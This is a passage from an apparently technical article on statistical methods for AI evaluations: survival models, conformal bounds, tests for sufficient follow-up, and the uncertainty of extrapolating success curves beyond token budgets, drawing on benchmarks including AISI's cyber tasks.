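A Weibull model allows the hazard to rise or fall as a run uses more tokens. The hazard after t tokens is a × k × t^(k−1), where a sets its scale and k, the shape, determines whether it rises or falls. The hazard is constant if k = 1, falls by 38% between 10M and 50M tokens if k = 0.7, and grows in proportion to t if k = 2, so that it is five times as high at 50M as at 10M. For a given k, the best estimate of a is the number of events divided by the sum of tᵏ over all runs. When k = 1, this is the constant-hazard estimate, the number of events divided by total tokens.

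The success and error hazards can have different shapes. The table keeps the observed 30% and applies different assumptions to the ten unfinished runs.

| Assumption after 10M tokens | Forecast of F(50M) |
|---|---|
| None | 30% to 80% |
| No late successes | 30% |
| Success hazard falls (k = 0.7), error hazard rises (k = 2) | 39% |
| Both hazards fall (k = 0.7) | 52% |
| Both hazards constant | 58% |
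| Both hazards rise (k = 2) | 60% |
| Success hazard rises (k = 2), error hazard falls (k = 0.7) | 75% |

We can't tell from the 20 runs which of these Weibull models is right. A likelihood-ratio test, which compares how probable the data are under each model and under the best-fitting one, rejects none of them at the 5% level. The three forecasts with matching shapes are close because they all assume that both hazards change together, which keeps successes at 60% of all endings however long the runs continue. That 60% is estimated from 6 successes in 10 endings, for which the exact interval is 26% to 88%. When the two shapes can differ, the forecasts cover most of the range that was possible without a model.

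More runs at the old cap would make the hazard estimates before 10M more precise, but they would not show whether the same formula holds afterwards. Jiang and colleagues' estimates suggest caution about assuming that it does. In all ten configurations, the hazard of a correct answer rose early and then declined, a pattern that a Weibull hazard cannot fit because it can only rise, only fall or stay level. For several models, the hazard of a wrong answer eventually overtook that of a correct one, so the mix of correct and wrong answers also changed over time.

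Jiang and colleagues also tested how much accuracy is lost by assuming constant hazards. They fitted their full model and a constant-hazard version to 1,400 of the questions, applied the same correction for differences in difficulty to both, and predicted pass@k on the other 1,387 questions at six budgets for every k up to ten. The average error was 0.9 percentage points for the full model and 6.4 points for the constant-hazard version. At 1,024 tokens, the measured pass@10 was 84%, and the constant-hazard prediction was 73%. At the full budget of 4,096 tokens, however, the constant-hazard version was closer to the measured value. Jiang and colleagues model nothing beyond their cap, so these errors show how poorly a constant hazard can fit data that an evaluator already has, but they don't measure the error of a forecast beyond the cap.

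A falling hazard is also easy to misread, because the average can fall even when no individual run's hazard changes. For example, a benchmark might have equal numbers of easy and hard tasks, with no run ever answering wrongly. Runs on easy tasks might have a constant success hazard of 0.2 per million tokens, and runs on hard tasks a constant 0.01. The average hazard starts at 0.105. By 10M tokens, most runs on easy tasks have succeeded, so the unfinished runs are mainly on hard tasks and their average hazard has dropped to 0.035.

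*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) shows that any Weibull curve with a shape below 1 can come from a mixture of constant hazards. The paper models the hazard of failure over task length in human time, to which *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) fitted a constant rate, but the mathematics is the same on any scale. In one of Zhao's simulations, every task had a constant hazard and the fitted shape was 0.53. A Weibull fit to a whole benchmark therefore cannot show that an individual run's chance of success falls as it continues. The cause of the decline may not matter for forecasting the benchmark's average, but it does matter to someone deciding whether to continue a particular run, since a run with a constant hazard is as promising after 10M tokens as it was at the start.

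### Bounds with a guarantee

Some evaluators need to know how large a budget a task will require rather than how often runs succeed within a given budget. Conformal methods provide a bound on the required budget and adjust it according to how often earlier bounds failed, so the guarantee does not depend on modeling the hazard correctly.

*How Efficient Is Your Agent?* (Lotan, Feldman and Romano, 2026) applies the idea to a stream of tasks under a limited budget. Before each task, a model predicts an upper bound on the number of interactions the agent will need to succeed, with a target such as 90% of tasks finishing within their bounds. The method then randomly either runs the agent up to that bound or skips the task. The bound fails if the agent reaches it without succeeding. A failure on a task that had a one-in-five chance of being run counts five times, to make up for failures that the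 skipped tasks would have revealed. A further correction uses the prediction model's estimate of the failure rate to reduce noise, and it averages to zero even when that estimate is wrong. The method raises later bounds when failures are frequent and lowers them when failures are rare.

Because the draw does not depend on how the run would go, the censoring is uninformative by design. Lotan and colleagues prove that, with a chosen high probability, average coverage over the stream is at least the target minus a remainder that can be calculated from the data. The guarantee applies only to the average, not to any particular task or type of task, and it assumes that the program that checks for success is reliable.

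They tested the method on logs of a software agent, with ten repetitions of 1,000 tasks, a target of 90% and an average allowance of 15 interactions per task. The bounds held for 89.5% of tasks and averaged 113 interactions. A simpler conformal method also met the target, but its bounds were larger than necessary, averaging 258 interactions and holding for 97.4% of tasks. The raw predictions averaged 80 interactions and held for only 81.7% of tasks. Every task in these logs had a finite time, because its time was the number of interactions recorded in its run. Under the definition, however, a task that the agent never solves has an infinite time, which no finite bound can cover. In the 20-run example, where 20% of runs had already ended in wrong answers, no budget would be large enough for a 90% bound.

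For safety testing, a lower bound can be more useful. *Calibrated Predictive Lower Bounds on Time-to-Unsafe-Sampling in LLMs* (2025) gives a lower bound on how many responses a model will generate for a prompt before it produces an unsafe one. Here too, evaluators choose how many responses to sample for each prompt. The guarantee holds for finite samples and any distribution of prompts.

Lotan and colleagues also require every bound to have a fixed minimum chance of being tested. An average allowance of 15 interactions could support bounds of 113 only because some runs were allowed to run that long. An evaluator who always stopped at 50 interactions could not use the method to guarantee a bound of 113.

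## Has the success curve flattened, or did the runs just stop?

An evaluator who cannot run a larger budget can check whether the success curve levelled off by the cap, in which case a larger budget might seem unnecessary. METR calls the score where the curve levels off the "score at practical plateau". The idea relies on the curve being concave, meaning that each extra token adds no more than the one before.

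Some success curves are not concave, so a curve can be flat before it rises. No model finished AISI's simulated network attack with fewer than 30M tokens, so an evaluator who stopped at 20M and counted only complete attacks would have drawn a flat line at zero. A small slope at the cap describes only the last part of the tested range and doesn't establish that success would stay level at every larger budget.

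### Curves for seven benchmarks

McFadyen and colleagues drew success curves for 12 models released between April 2025 and April 2026. In their main experiment, they ran six of the models (Claude Opus 4, 4.5 and 4.6, and GPT-5, 5.2 and 5.4) on five benchmarks with the same harness. The curves for two cybersecurity benchmarks come from earlier AISI tests, which covered ten models on one benchmark and five on the other.

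When a conversation passed 130,000 tokens, the harness replaced its older turns with a summary so that the run could continue. Each of the six models made ten runs per task. In five runs, the model received only an acknowledgement after each answer. In the other five, the harness reported whether each answer was correct and ended the run at the first correct one. Most tasks score 0 or 1, but HealthBench gives partial credit, and The Last Ones, the simulated network attack, scores the share of 32 steps completed. On those two benchmarks, a run counts toward the curve only once it reaches its best score.

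| Benchmark | Tasks | Cap in tokens | Average gain over the usual budget | Models still improving at the cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TerminalBench (command-line work) | 86 | 10M | 1.3 points (from 7.3M) | 6 of 6 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software) | 100 | 30M | 0.3 points (from 16M) | Mixed |
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 12 | 10M | 11.7 points (from 1M) | Mostly the newer ones |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 100 | 5M | 11.9 points (from 64,000) | 1 of 6 without feedback, 2 of 6 with it |
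| HealthBench Hard (medical advice) | 100 | 10M | 0.3 points (from 16,000) | 0 of 6 |
| AISI cyber tasks | 71 | 50M | – | 10 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | 1 | 100M | – | 3 of 5 |

The small gains on the two software benchmarks depend on where the comparison starts. McFadyen and colleagues started from the most generous time or turn limits in published tests, converted into tokens. AISI reports that raising the budget from 1M to 10M tokens improved performance on software tasks by about 25%.

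### The slope at the cap

The last column of the table comes from a rule about the final doubling of the budget:

g_cap = [y(cap) − y(cap/2)] / log₁₀(2)

Here y(cap) is the success rate at the cap and y(cap/2) is the rate at half the cap. Dividing by log₁₀(2), which is 0.301, converts the gain over one doubling into a gain per tenfold increase in budget. McFadyen and colleagues call growth weak if it is below 1 percentage point per tenfold increase, and present this threshold as a descriptive convention rather than a test.

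On The Last Ones, two curves fell below the threshold, those of the oldest model tested, Sonnet 4.5, and the newest, Mythos Preview. The researchers think Sonnet 4.5's curve flattened because the model apparently couldn't get further, and Mythos Preview's because it had already completed most of the steps. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models levelled off first, and the newer ones generally kept improving.

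A threshold of 1 point per tenfold increase in budget equals 0.3 points over the last doubling. On a benchmark with 100 tasks and five runs per task, that is 1.5 runs out of 500, so the curve counts as flat with one success in the second half of the budget and as rising with two. In FrontierMath's 60 runs on 12 tasks, a single late success gives a slope of 5.5 points per tenfold increase, so the curve counts as flat only if no run succeeded in the second half. On The Last Ones, one extra step in one of the five runs gives a slope of 2.1.

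Chance can therefore decide whether an evaluator calls a curve flat. Suppose the curve rises by 2 points per tenfold increase, twice the threshold. The evaluator would expect three late successes in 500 runs. About 20% of the time, though, they would see none or one and call the curve flat. If the true slope were half the threshold, they would see two or more late successes about 17% of the time and would not call it flat.

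SWE-Bench Pro's average gain of 0.27 points between 16M and 30M tokens equals 1.0 point per tenfold increase in tokens, almost exactly the threshold. Opus 4.5 passed the threshold only without feedback and Opus 4.6 only with it, a pattern that one or two runs could produce. The evidence from TerminalBench is much stronger, because its gain of 1.26 points between 7.3M and 10M tokens equals about 9 points per tenfold increase.

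A slope needs a confidence interval like any other estimate. An evaluator can take the exact binomial interval for the share of runs that succeeded between half the cap and the cap, then divide both ends by 0.301 (log₁₀ 2).

| Successes in the second half of the budget | Slope, in points per tenfold increase | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0 of 500 runs | 0 | 0 to 2.4 |
| 1 of 500 runs | 0.7 | 0.02 to 3.7 |
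| 2 of 500 runs | 1.3 | 0.2 to 4.8 |
| 2 of 20 runs (the running example) | 33 | 4 to 105 |
| 0 of 1,225 runs | 0 | 0 to 1.0 |

Even with no late successes, it takes about 1,200 runs to show that the slope is below the threshold, so 500 are too few. These intervals also treat the runs as independent, although late successes probably cluster in the few tasks that need nearly the whole budget. In the extreme case, where all five runs of a task succeed late or none do, 500 runs provide only as much information about similar tasks as 100 independent observations. The upper limit on the slope after no late successes would then be 12 points per tenfold increase.

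### Why the runs ended

Even a precisely measured slope of zero could mean either that the models had nothing more to gain or that the harness had already stopped the runs. McFadyen and colleagues recorded how each run ended, and the next table gives the results for runs with feedback.

| Benchmark | Correct | Stopped for repeating an answer | Reached the token cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| TerminalBench | 65.8% | 21.0% | 13.2% |
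| SWE-Bench Pro | 68.7% | 31.0% | 0.3% |
| FrontierMath | 64.7% | 30.3% | 5.0% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 49.5% | 46.2% | 4.2% |
| HealthBench Hard | 0% (no full marks) | 99.5% | 0.5% |

For the four benchmarks with pass-or-fail scoring, the last column shows the most that a larger cap could add if nothing else changed. On SWE-Bench Pro that is 0.3 points, so those curves were close to a ceiling, which the slope alone could not establish. But that ceiling depends on the harness as well as the model. A stopping rule ended 31% of runs for repetition, and nobody knows how many of them would have succeeded if allowed to continue. Without that rule, eventual success could be anywhere from 69% to 100%.

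On most benchmarks, the repetition rule applies only to answers that a model submits with no other work in between. On HealthBench and Humanity's Last Exam, models have no tools, so every turn is a submission and three equivalent answers in a row end the run. All HealthBench runs without feedback ended this way. A success curve must be flat once every run has ended, and HealthBench's curves were flat from 16,000 tokens onwards. The models could still do better than these curves show, since dividing the same budget among ten separate runs raised the share of tasks solved from 50% to 78% (counting any score above the median as a solution).

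A curve can also flatten because the model isn't told when its answer is wrong. On Humanity's Last Exam, scores rose 8.3 points between 64,000 and 5M tokens without this feedback and 15.5 points with it. Opus 4 had levelled off without feedback but was still improving at the cap with it. Without feedback, a model tends to resubmit its wrong answer, which triggers the repetition rule, instead of looking for another. The higher curve is relevant only where a user could also check answers, for instance by running code. Few users could identify a dozen wrong answers to an open-ended expert question.

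A turn limit has the same effect. Published tests of SWE-Bench Pro stop runs after 50 to 250 turns, which McFadyen and colleagues estimate at 473,000 to 16M tokens. An evaluator who allowed 30M tokens but kept the 50-turn limit would see the curve level off at roughly half a million tokens, and very few runs would reach the token cap. Counting only the runs that ran out of tokens would then make the budget look ample when it wasn't.

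McFadyen and colleagues warn that weak growth under their protocol does not rule out larger gains with other tools or ways of spending tokens. They used one general-purpose harness, and their repetition judge may be stricter on some benchmarks than on others. FrontierMath contributed only 12 public problems, some of which newer models may have seen in training. They also caution that a benchmark's average curve can hide large differences between its tasks.

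### Reach, reliability and efficiency

McFadyen and colleagues split the progress from older to newer models into three parts. Reach is the share of tasks that a model "unlocks" by solving them in at least two runs. Reliability is its success rate on the tasks it has unlocked, and efficiency is the number of output tokens it needs to solve them. The table gives the estimated change from the oldest model to the newest for a task of average difficulty.

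| Benchmark | Reach | Reliability | Tokens per solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | +63 points | +61 points | No clear change |
| AISI cyber tasks | +49 points | +22 points | −75% |
| TerminalBench | +25 points | +15 points | −33% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | +19 points | +22 points | No clear change |
| HealthBench Hard | +10 points | No clear change | −49% |
| SWE-Bench Pro | +4 points | +10 points | −19% |

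Newer models improved mainly by solving more tasks and solving them more consistently. On the cyber tasks, FrontierMath and TerminalBench, gains in the number of tasks solved were largest among hard tasks. These gains are averages, and AISI found that newer models did worse than their predecessors on roughly 10% to 30% of tasks, depending on the benchmark.

Reach and reliability are harder to separate than the table suggests. An older model that succeeds in 10% of runs on a task has a 26% chance of unlocking it in ten runs, while a newer model that succeeds in 30% has an 85% chance. An evaluator could count that improvement as new reach even though the older model could already solve the task. The split also compares models at the full budget, so it doesn't measure how much of each gain came from the extra tokens.

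AISI is now working on "minimum informative budgets", which it plans to set by checking whether more compute still lets a model solve tasks it couldn't solve with less. Those tasks matter most for dangerous capabilities, but AISI still needs a way to tell when the number of solvable tasks has stopped rising for good.

### Cases that never have the event

Cancer researchers face the same problem. A survival curve that levels off at 30% may mean that 30% of patients are cured, or that the study ended before they relapsed. Mixture cure models divide the population into a share that will never have the event being studied and a remainder that follows an ordinary survival curve. *A parametric framework for assessing and estimating sufficient follow-up time* (Silva-Resende, Alvares and colleagues, 2026) traces these models to Boag in 1949 and to Berkson and Gage in 1952.

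In an AI evaluation the event is success, so the "cured" cases are, confusingly, the runs that would never succeed. The model for the success curve is

F(t) = q × F₀(t)

where q is the share of runs that would eventually succeed, and F₀(t) is the proportion of those that have done so by t tokens. The plateau is q. Runs that end with a wrong answer belong to the share that never succeeds.

In the 20-run example, any q from 30% to 80% fits the curve up to the cap equally well. To find the true value, the evaluator has to observe runs for at least as long as the slowest eventual success takes. Statisticians call this condition sufficient follow-up.

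Estimating q requires sufficient follow-up even after we choose a formula for F₀. *A Tutorial for Evaluating Cure Model Appropriateness* (Mudunkotuwa, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) explains that with a common formula such as the Weibull, only one value of q can produce a given complete curve. But the data contain only the part of the curve before the cutoff.

Suppose all the runs that can succeed have the same constant hazard. The example's curve rose by 20 points in the first 5M tokens and by 10 in the next 5M. Each further 5M would add half as much as the last, which gives a plateau of 40%. If one of the four early successes had come after 5M, the curve would have risen by 15 points in each half, and the same calculation would give no plateau. If one of the two late successes had come before 5M, the plateau would be 31%.

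Medical studies have checked such estimates against later data. Mudunkotuwa and colleagues describe an analysis of six cancer trials, each at two lengths of follow-up. Average survival estimated from the early data could differ meaningfully from the later estimate, and the direction of the difference was unpredictable. In one of their own examples, a transplant study with 48 patients, the first year of follow-up supported a cure model but the full 1.6 years did not. They suspected that reporting had changed after the first year, when active monitoring ended.

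### Testing for sufficient follow-up

In the 1990s, Maller and Zhou proposed a test that starts from the assumption that follow-up was too short. It measures the gap between the last event and the longest observation, then counts the events in a window of the same length ending at the last event. If events were still happening when the study ended, the gap should be short and the window should contain few events. Many events in the window followed by a long gap suggest that the study ran long enough.

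Mudunkotuwa and colleagues applied a version of the test to 261 leukaemia patients. The last event came at 1,679 days and the longest observation was 2,659 days, a gap of 980 days. The 980 days before that gap contained 19 events, above the critical value of 9.41, so they concluded that follow-up was sufficient.

Maller, Resnick and Shemehsavar (2021) derived that critical value in *Exact and Asymptotic Tests for Sufficient Followup in Censored Survival Data*. They proved that, in large samples with insufficient follow-up, the chance of at least k events in the window is (3/4)ᵏ. In their data on 4,248 patients with one type of brain cancer, the curve seemed to level off with 32% apparently cured. The last death came at 435 months and follow-up ended at 503, but the window contained only three events. Because (3/4)³ is 0.42, they could not reject insufficient follow-up.

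*Testing for sufficient follow-up in censored survival data by using extremes* (Xie, Escobar-Bach and Van Keilegom, 2023) reports simulations in which the test indicated sufficient follow-up much more often than its nominal error rate allowed, especially in longer studies. Klebanov and Yakovlev objected that extending a study could weaken the evidence for sufficient follow-up. Maller and colleagues replied that this is correct behaviour, because a late event shows that the earlier lack of events was misleading. They accept, however, that one or a few late events can change the result.

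Xie and colleagues start from the opposite assumption, that follow-up was sufficient, and reject it if an extrapolation from the end of the curve lies well above the observed plateau. This is risky for an evaluator with limited data, because the test may fail to reject only because there were too few cases. In one of their simulations with insufficient follow-up, the test detected the problem 13% of the time with 400 cases and 94% of the time with 1,800.

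The original condition may also be too strict. Yuen and Musta (2024), in *Testing for sufficient follow-up in survival data with a cure fraction*, point out that it requires a time after which the event is impossible, but very late relapses can happen, though rarely. They call follow-up "practically" sufficient if at most a small share of eventual events, such as 1%, would happen after the study ends. Mudunkotuwa and colleagues note that statisticians have not agreed on how far the condition can be relaxed.

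Other methods use a fitted cure model to estimate how many events are still to come. Silva-Resende and colleagues also calculate how much longer a study should run. For the 20-run example, the constant-hazard fit with a 40% plateau implies that 99% of eventual successes would occur by 33M tokens. That figure depends on the fit, which a single run could overturn.

### What a hard cap changes

The (3/4)ᵏ rule assumes that observation times are spread continuously up to the longest one, as when patients join a trial on different dates. A hard cap breaks this assumption because all unfinished runs stop at the same point. If successes are still arriving at a steady rate when the cap is reached, the chance of at least k further successes in the window is (1/2)ᵏ instead. Five such successes would then be enough to reject a steady rate at the 5% level, rather than about ten.

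In the 20-run example, the last success came at 9M tokens, 1M before the cap. The 1M tokens before that success contain one more, at 8M. If successes were still occurring, the chance of at least one in that window would be 1/2, so these data provide no evidence that successes had stopped.

If all six successes had instead come within the first 4M tokens, the window would contain the other five. Since (1/2)⁵ is 3%, the evaluator could reject the idea that successes were still arriving steadily at 10M. Even so, some of the ten unfinished runs might still succeed at 15M by a longer route. Maller and colleagues' result assumes that, when follow-up is insufficient, events are still occurring around the cutoff, so it does not rule out a pause followed by more successes.

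Yuen and Musta's test suits a hard cap better because its theory allows many observations to end at the same moment. It assumes that the rate of new events never increases near the end of the study or afterwards, and it requires the analyst to choose a distant time by which practically all events would have happened. The assumption about the rate also gives evaluators a simple bound. If a success curve rose by 0.3 points between 5M and 10M tokens, it could rise by at most 2.4 points between 10M and 50M, because that interval is eight times as long. Sampling error would widen this bound, and a group of tasks that become solvable only at 30M tokens would invalidate it.

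Showing that at most 1% of eventual successes are missing is much harder. If 30% of runs succeed by 10M tokens and the distant endpoint is 50M, the curve would have to be rising by less than 0.04 percentage points per 5M tokens at the cap, or about one run in 2,700. Yuen and Musta also found that all the tests they tried performed very poorly when few cases could ever have the event and censoring was heavy. Hard tasks with rare successes and many unfinished runs meet both conditions.

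Pooling tasks makes the curve harder to interpret, because success on easy tasks may have levelled off while success on a few hard ones is still rising. Yuen, Musta and Van Keilegom (2025) extend the relaxed test to groups with different cure rates and event times in *Testing for sufficient follow-up in cure models with categorical covariates*. They found that requiring every group to pass its own test is too conservative, often failing to recognise sufficient follow-up. An evaluator with five runs per task has far too little data to test each task, but could compare broader groups, such as tasks that take a skilled person minutes and tasks that take hours.

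## How far can a fitted curve be trusted beyond the data?

If a success curve is still rising at the cap, an evaluator can fit a formula to it and use the formula to predict the score at a larger budget. Such a formula describes only the average score at each budget, whereas a survival model describes when individual runs end. Several very different formulas usually fit the same data.

### The usual formulas

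In the table, y is the score and t is the budget in millions of tokens.

| Curve | Formula | Meaning of the parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Log-linear | y = a + b log₁₀ t | a is the score at 1M tokens; b is the gain from each tenfold increase in budget |
| Power law | y = A − D t^(−γ) | A is the ceiling; D is the gap below it at 1M tokens; each tenfold increase divides the gap by 10^γ |
| Logistic in log budget | y = A / (1 + (t_mid/t)^β) | A is the ceiling; t_mid is the budget that gives half of A; β sets the steepness |

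Researchers also call the logistic curve a sigmoid or log-sigmoid. Around t_mid it is almost straight on a logarithmic axis, so it resembles the log-linear curve. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) shows that the logistic curve turns into a power law far above t_mid. A log-linear curve has no ceiling, so it must eventually fail for any score with a maximum.

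### Three scores, four forecasts

Suppose an evaluator measures success rates of 10% at 1M tokens, 20% at 3.16M and 30% at 10M. Each √10-fold (about 3.16-fold) increase in budget adds 10 percentage points, so the scores lie exactly on the log-linear curve y = 10 + 20 log₁₀ t, where t is the budget in millions of tokens.

The three scores also lie exactly on a logistic with a ceiling of 40%. The ratio of the score to the gap below the ceiling is 10/30, then 20/20, then 30/10, so it triples at each step. This makes t_mid 3.16M and β 0.954. Two more steps, to a budget of 100M tokens, raise the ratio to 27 and the score to 40% × 27/28, or 38.6%. Another two steps, to 1 billion tokens, raise the score to 40% × 243/244, or 39.8%.

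Two other S-shaped curves pass through the same scores. One is the log-Gompertz curve, y = A exp(−(t₀/t)^c), and the other is a Weibull curve with a ceiling, y = A(1 − exp(−(t/λ)^k)).

| Curve through the three scores | Ceiling | Forecast at 100M | Forecast at 1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-linear | None | 50% | 70% |
| Log-Gompertz | 53% | 43.7% | 49.7% |
| Logistic | 40% | 38.6% | 39.8% |
| Weibull | 33% | 33.0% | 33.0% |

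Between 1M and 10M tokens, the log-linear and logistic curves are never more than 0.4 points apart. Even their slopes over the last doubling before the cap are nearly the same, at 20 and 19 points per tenfold increase in tokens. An evaluator would need several thousand runs within the tested range to tell them apart, but about 150 runs at 100M tokens would usually be enough.

### Why the ceiling is so uncertain

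At budgets well below t_mid, the logistic is approximately A(t/t_mid)^β, so doubling A and increasing t_mid to compensate gives almost the same curve in that range. Distinguishing a high, distant ceiling from a lower, nearer one requires data from the part where the curve bends.

Small changes in the last score therefore have large effects. Suppose each of the three scores came from 20 runs, so one success is worth 5 points. The table keeps the scores at 1M and 3.16M fixed and varies only the number of successes at 10M.

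| Successes by 10M | Logistic ceiling | Logistic forecast at 100M | Log-linear forecast at 100M |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 of 20 | 27% | 27% | 41% |
| 6 of 20 | 40% | 39% | 50% |
| 7 of 20 | 80% | 65% | 59% |

The power law has the same problem. Its gains must shrink by a constant factor at each step, so it cannot pass exactly through three scores with equal gains. If the score at 10M were 28%, the gains would be 10 and 8 points, each later gain would be 0.8 times the one before, and the ceiling would be 60%. If the score were 29%, the ceiling would be 110%, which is impossible.

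Real data show how unstable a fitted ceiling can be. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) tracked a 14-billion-parameter model during reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers on practice tasks. After 200 training steps on mathematics and code, the model scored 36.7% on the programming benchmark LiveCodeBench. A logistic curve fitted to the same scores had a ceiling of 48.5% when they measured compute in GPU-hours (hours of work by one AI chip) and 38.0% when they counted training steps. For a second run, trained only on mathematics, the fitted ceiling on this benchmark was 100%, the highest value they allowed.

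### Error bars on a cumulative curve

Most curve-fitting software assumes that the errors at different points are independent, but the errors along one success curve are correlated because a run that succeeds by 1M tokens also counts as a success at 3.16M and 10M. If the same n runs supply the scores at two budgets s < t, the covariance of their errors is F(s)(1 − F(t))/n. For true success rates of F(s) = 20% and F(t) = 30%, the correlation is 0.76.

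An unusually lucky set of runs therefore raises neighbouring points together, so the points still lie close to a smooth line. Ordinary regression gives intervals that are too narrow because it estimates the error from the scatter around that line. In the example there is no scatter, so the regression interval for the log-linear forecast at 100M has zero width. If the scores came from 100 independent runs, the actual standard error of that forecast would be about 8 points, for a 95% interval of roughly 34% to 66%.

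Reading more data points off the same curve makes the mistake worse, because the extra data points contain almost no new information. With 50 evenly spaced data points from those 100 runs, ordinary regression would typically give the slope a standard error of about 0.6 points per tenfold increase, while the actual standard error would be about 4.5 points.

A better method is to resample whole runs, rebuild the success curve and refit the formula each time. If the claim concerns a wider set of similar tasks, the evaluator should resample whole tasks. The resulting interval covers sampling error but assumes that the formula is right. The 34% to 66% range applies only if the log-linear curve continues to 100M, and it excludes the Weibull forecast of 33%.

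### Forecasts for agents

In *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, AISI tested seven models, released between August 2024 and February 2026, on two simulated attacks: The Last Ones, which has 32 steps, and a 7-step attack on an industrial control system. Performance rose log-linearly with tokens per run, with gains of up to 59% between 10M and 100M tokens and no plateau. The newest model, Opus 4.6, averaged 9.8 steps on The Last Ones at 10M tokens. On the industrial system, the most recent models averaged only 1.2 to 1.4 steps.

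The abstract describes the trend within the tested range and reports no forecast for a budget left out of the fit. The trend cannot continue indefinitely, because no model can complete more than 32 steps. If a model averaged 9.8 steps at 10M tokens and gained 59% by 100M, a log-linear curve would add 5.8 steps per tenfold increase in budget and reach the maximum at about 70 billion tokens. McFadyen and colleagues later plotted success curves for the same attack, and the curves for two of the five models had flattened by 100M. In still later tests, a newer version of Mythos Preview completed the attack in 6 of 10 attempts, according to AISI. These results are for different models, so they don't test the original fits, but they show that the lack of a plateau in the first seven models does not hold for every model.

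*EdgeBench* (Zhu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), from ByteDance's Seed research group, tested fitted curves against later data. It gave five models 134 long tasks in science, software, mathematics and other fields. Each model attempted each task three times, for 12 hours each time. It could submit work repeatedly and receive feedback, and its score at any moment was its best so far. The researchers averaged the scores over all tasks, fitted a logistic curve to the first 6.5 hours and used it to predict the rest. The typical error (root mean square) was below 1 point on a 100-point scale for every model.

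That is a real forecast, but an easy one, because the held-out period ended at only 1.8 times the fitted time. The models' scores rose by just 2.0 to 4.5 points between 6 and 12 hours. A straight line in log time, drawn through the published scores at 4 and 6 hours, predicts all five 12-hour scores to within 1.5 points. The test is therefore weak evidence that the logistic is the right curve. Zhu and colleagues also fitted runs of 28 hours on 80 tasks and 72 hours on 18 tasks, but those fits used all the data, leaving none to test a forecast.

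Their main fits accounted for at least 99.7% of the variation in the average score over time (R² ≥ 0.997). Values this high are easy to reach when the average rises smoothly. In the three-score example, a straight line fitted to the logistic curve with a 40% ceiling between 1 million and 10 million tokens has an R² above 0.999, yet its forecast for 1 billion tokens is more than 30 points too high.

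When Zhu and colleagues compared formulas on the full 12-, 28- and 72-hour data, the typical error was 0.390 points for the logistic, 0.402 for the log-Gompertz and 0.404 for the Weibull. The log-linear curve did clearly worse, at 0.717, though it has one parameter fewer. The data thus favoured some kind of bend without showing which S-shaped curve was right. The researchers chose the logistic on theoretical grounds. In their model, the score grows in proportion to both what the agent has already achieved, which helps it to make further progress, and what remains to be achieved:

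dy / d(ln t) = β y (1 − y/A)

Zhu and colleagues compared one continuous 12-hour run with the best of six separate 2-hour runs on 17 tasks. Opus 4.8 averaged 43.0 points in the continuous run and 36.1 in the best of the six shorter runs, which they present as evidence that progress builds on itself. This result counts against a model of independent attempts, but it doesn't rule out a log-Gompertz curve, which could also describe cumulative progress. They say that the fitted ceiling applies to the period they studied and is not necessarily an upper limit on performance.

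Ruiloba Portilla (2026) draws a broader conclusion from weaker data in *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, a post from a fellowship at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Ruiloba Portilla plots benchmark scores against tokens used and concludes that performance plateaus past a certain number of tokens. The main curves average the ten best models in each band of token use, so different models supply different parts of a curve. A dip at high token counts may mean that the models using more tokens are weaker, not that a given model would stop improving. Ruiloba Portilla also fits straight lines, leaving out models that used more tokens than the top scorer and scored lower, but uses them to compare rates of improvement between half-year periods, not to predict scores at untested budgets.

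### Forecasts for training

Researchers have tested the same formulas on reinforcement learning. There the budget is training compute rather than tokens per run, so the results are only indirect evidence about agents. Khatri and colleagues trained a model with 8 billion parameters and measured its success rate on 1,000 held-out mathematics problems. They fitted a logistic curve to the scores between 1,500 and 50,000 GPU-hours, then continued training to 100,000. The later scores closely followed the forecast. The fitted ceiling was 64.5%, and refitting with the later data and the first 1,500 hours raised it only to 65.5%. For a larger model, a curve fitted up to 16,000 GPU-hours closely matched the scores up to 45,000, or 2.8 times the fitted budget.

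A power law fitted to the smaller model's data from 1,500 to 50,000 GPU-hours put the ceiling at 100%. Starting the fit at 5,000 hours lowered it to 74%. The power law found the correct ceiling only when fitted to data from high budgets, such as 30,000 to 60,000 hours, where the curve had already bent. The logistic's estimate stayed near 64.5% when the starting point changed, although the comparison somewhat favours the logistic because Khatri and colleagues searched only for logistic ceilings between 45% and 80%.

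To measure chance variation, the researchers trained three models separately with the same method. The ceilings differed by at most 1.5 points in either direction, and the researchers adopted 2 points as the margin of error. This margin reflects variation between training runs when the logistic is the right formula, and does not apply to training methods that break down. One widely used method became unstable after about 6,000 GPU-hours, when the model's answers increasingly ran past the length limit. A rising curve fitted to earlier scores would not have predicted that.

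Cheng and colleagues compared the log-linear and logistic curves by fitting both to the first 200 training steps of two runs. They then continued the runs to step 350, which took nearly twice the compute. Up to step 200, the curves were often almost indistinguishable, with an average R² above 0.99. After that, the run trained only on mathematics stayed closer to the log-linear forecast. The run trained on mathematics and code levelled off, and the log-linear curve increasingly overestimated its scores. Forecasts were more reliable for mathematics than for coding and planning, and for the average of five benchmarks than for some individual ones. The two runs used the same starting model and most of the same training problems, so a successful forecast for one system was a poor guide to which curve would work for a closely related one.

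Older research on learning curves, which usually plot a model's error against the number of training examples, also found no formula that was best in every case. *The Shape of Learning Curves* (2021), a review, describes one comparison in which a power law with a ceiling extrapolated best overall and another in which a simpler power law gave the best fit for decision trees on 12 of 14 datasets. Some problems produced exponential curves, and what is probably the largest study found that power laws often fitted well but were not always preferable to the alternatives. A second survey, *Learning Curves for Decision Making in Supervised Machine Learning* (2022), stresses that the family with the best fit to the observed points may not best predict later ones. For forecasting, an evaluator should therefore choose a formula by its errors on data not used to fit it.

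### Backtesting

Evaluators can measure extrapolation error with a backtest, in which they hide the high-budget results they already have and try to predict them. If runs were capped at 10M tokens, they could cut every record at 2M, fit each formula to what remains, and compare its predictions at 5M and 10M with the actual scores. Repeating this with different cutoffs shows how the error grows as the forecast extends further beyond the data.

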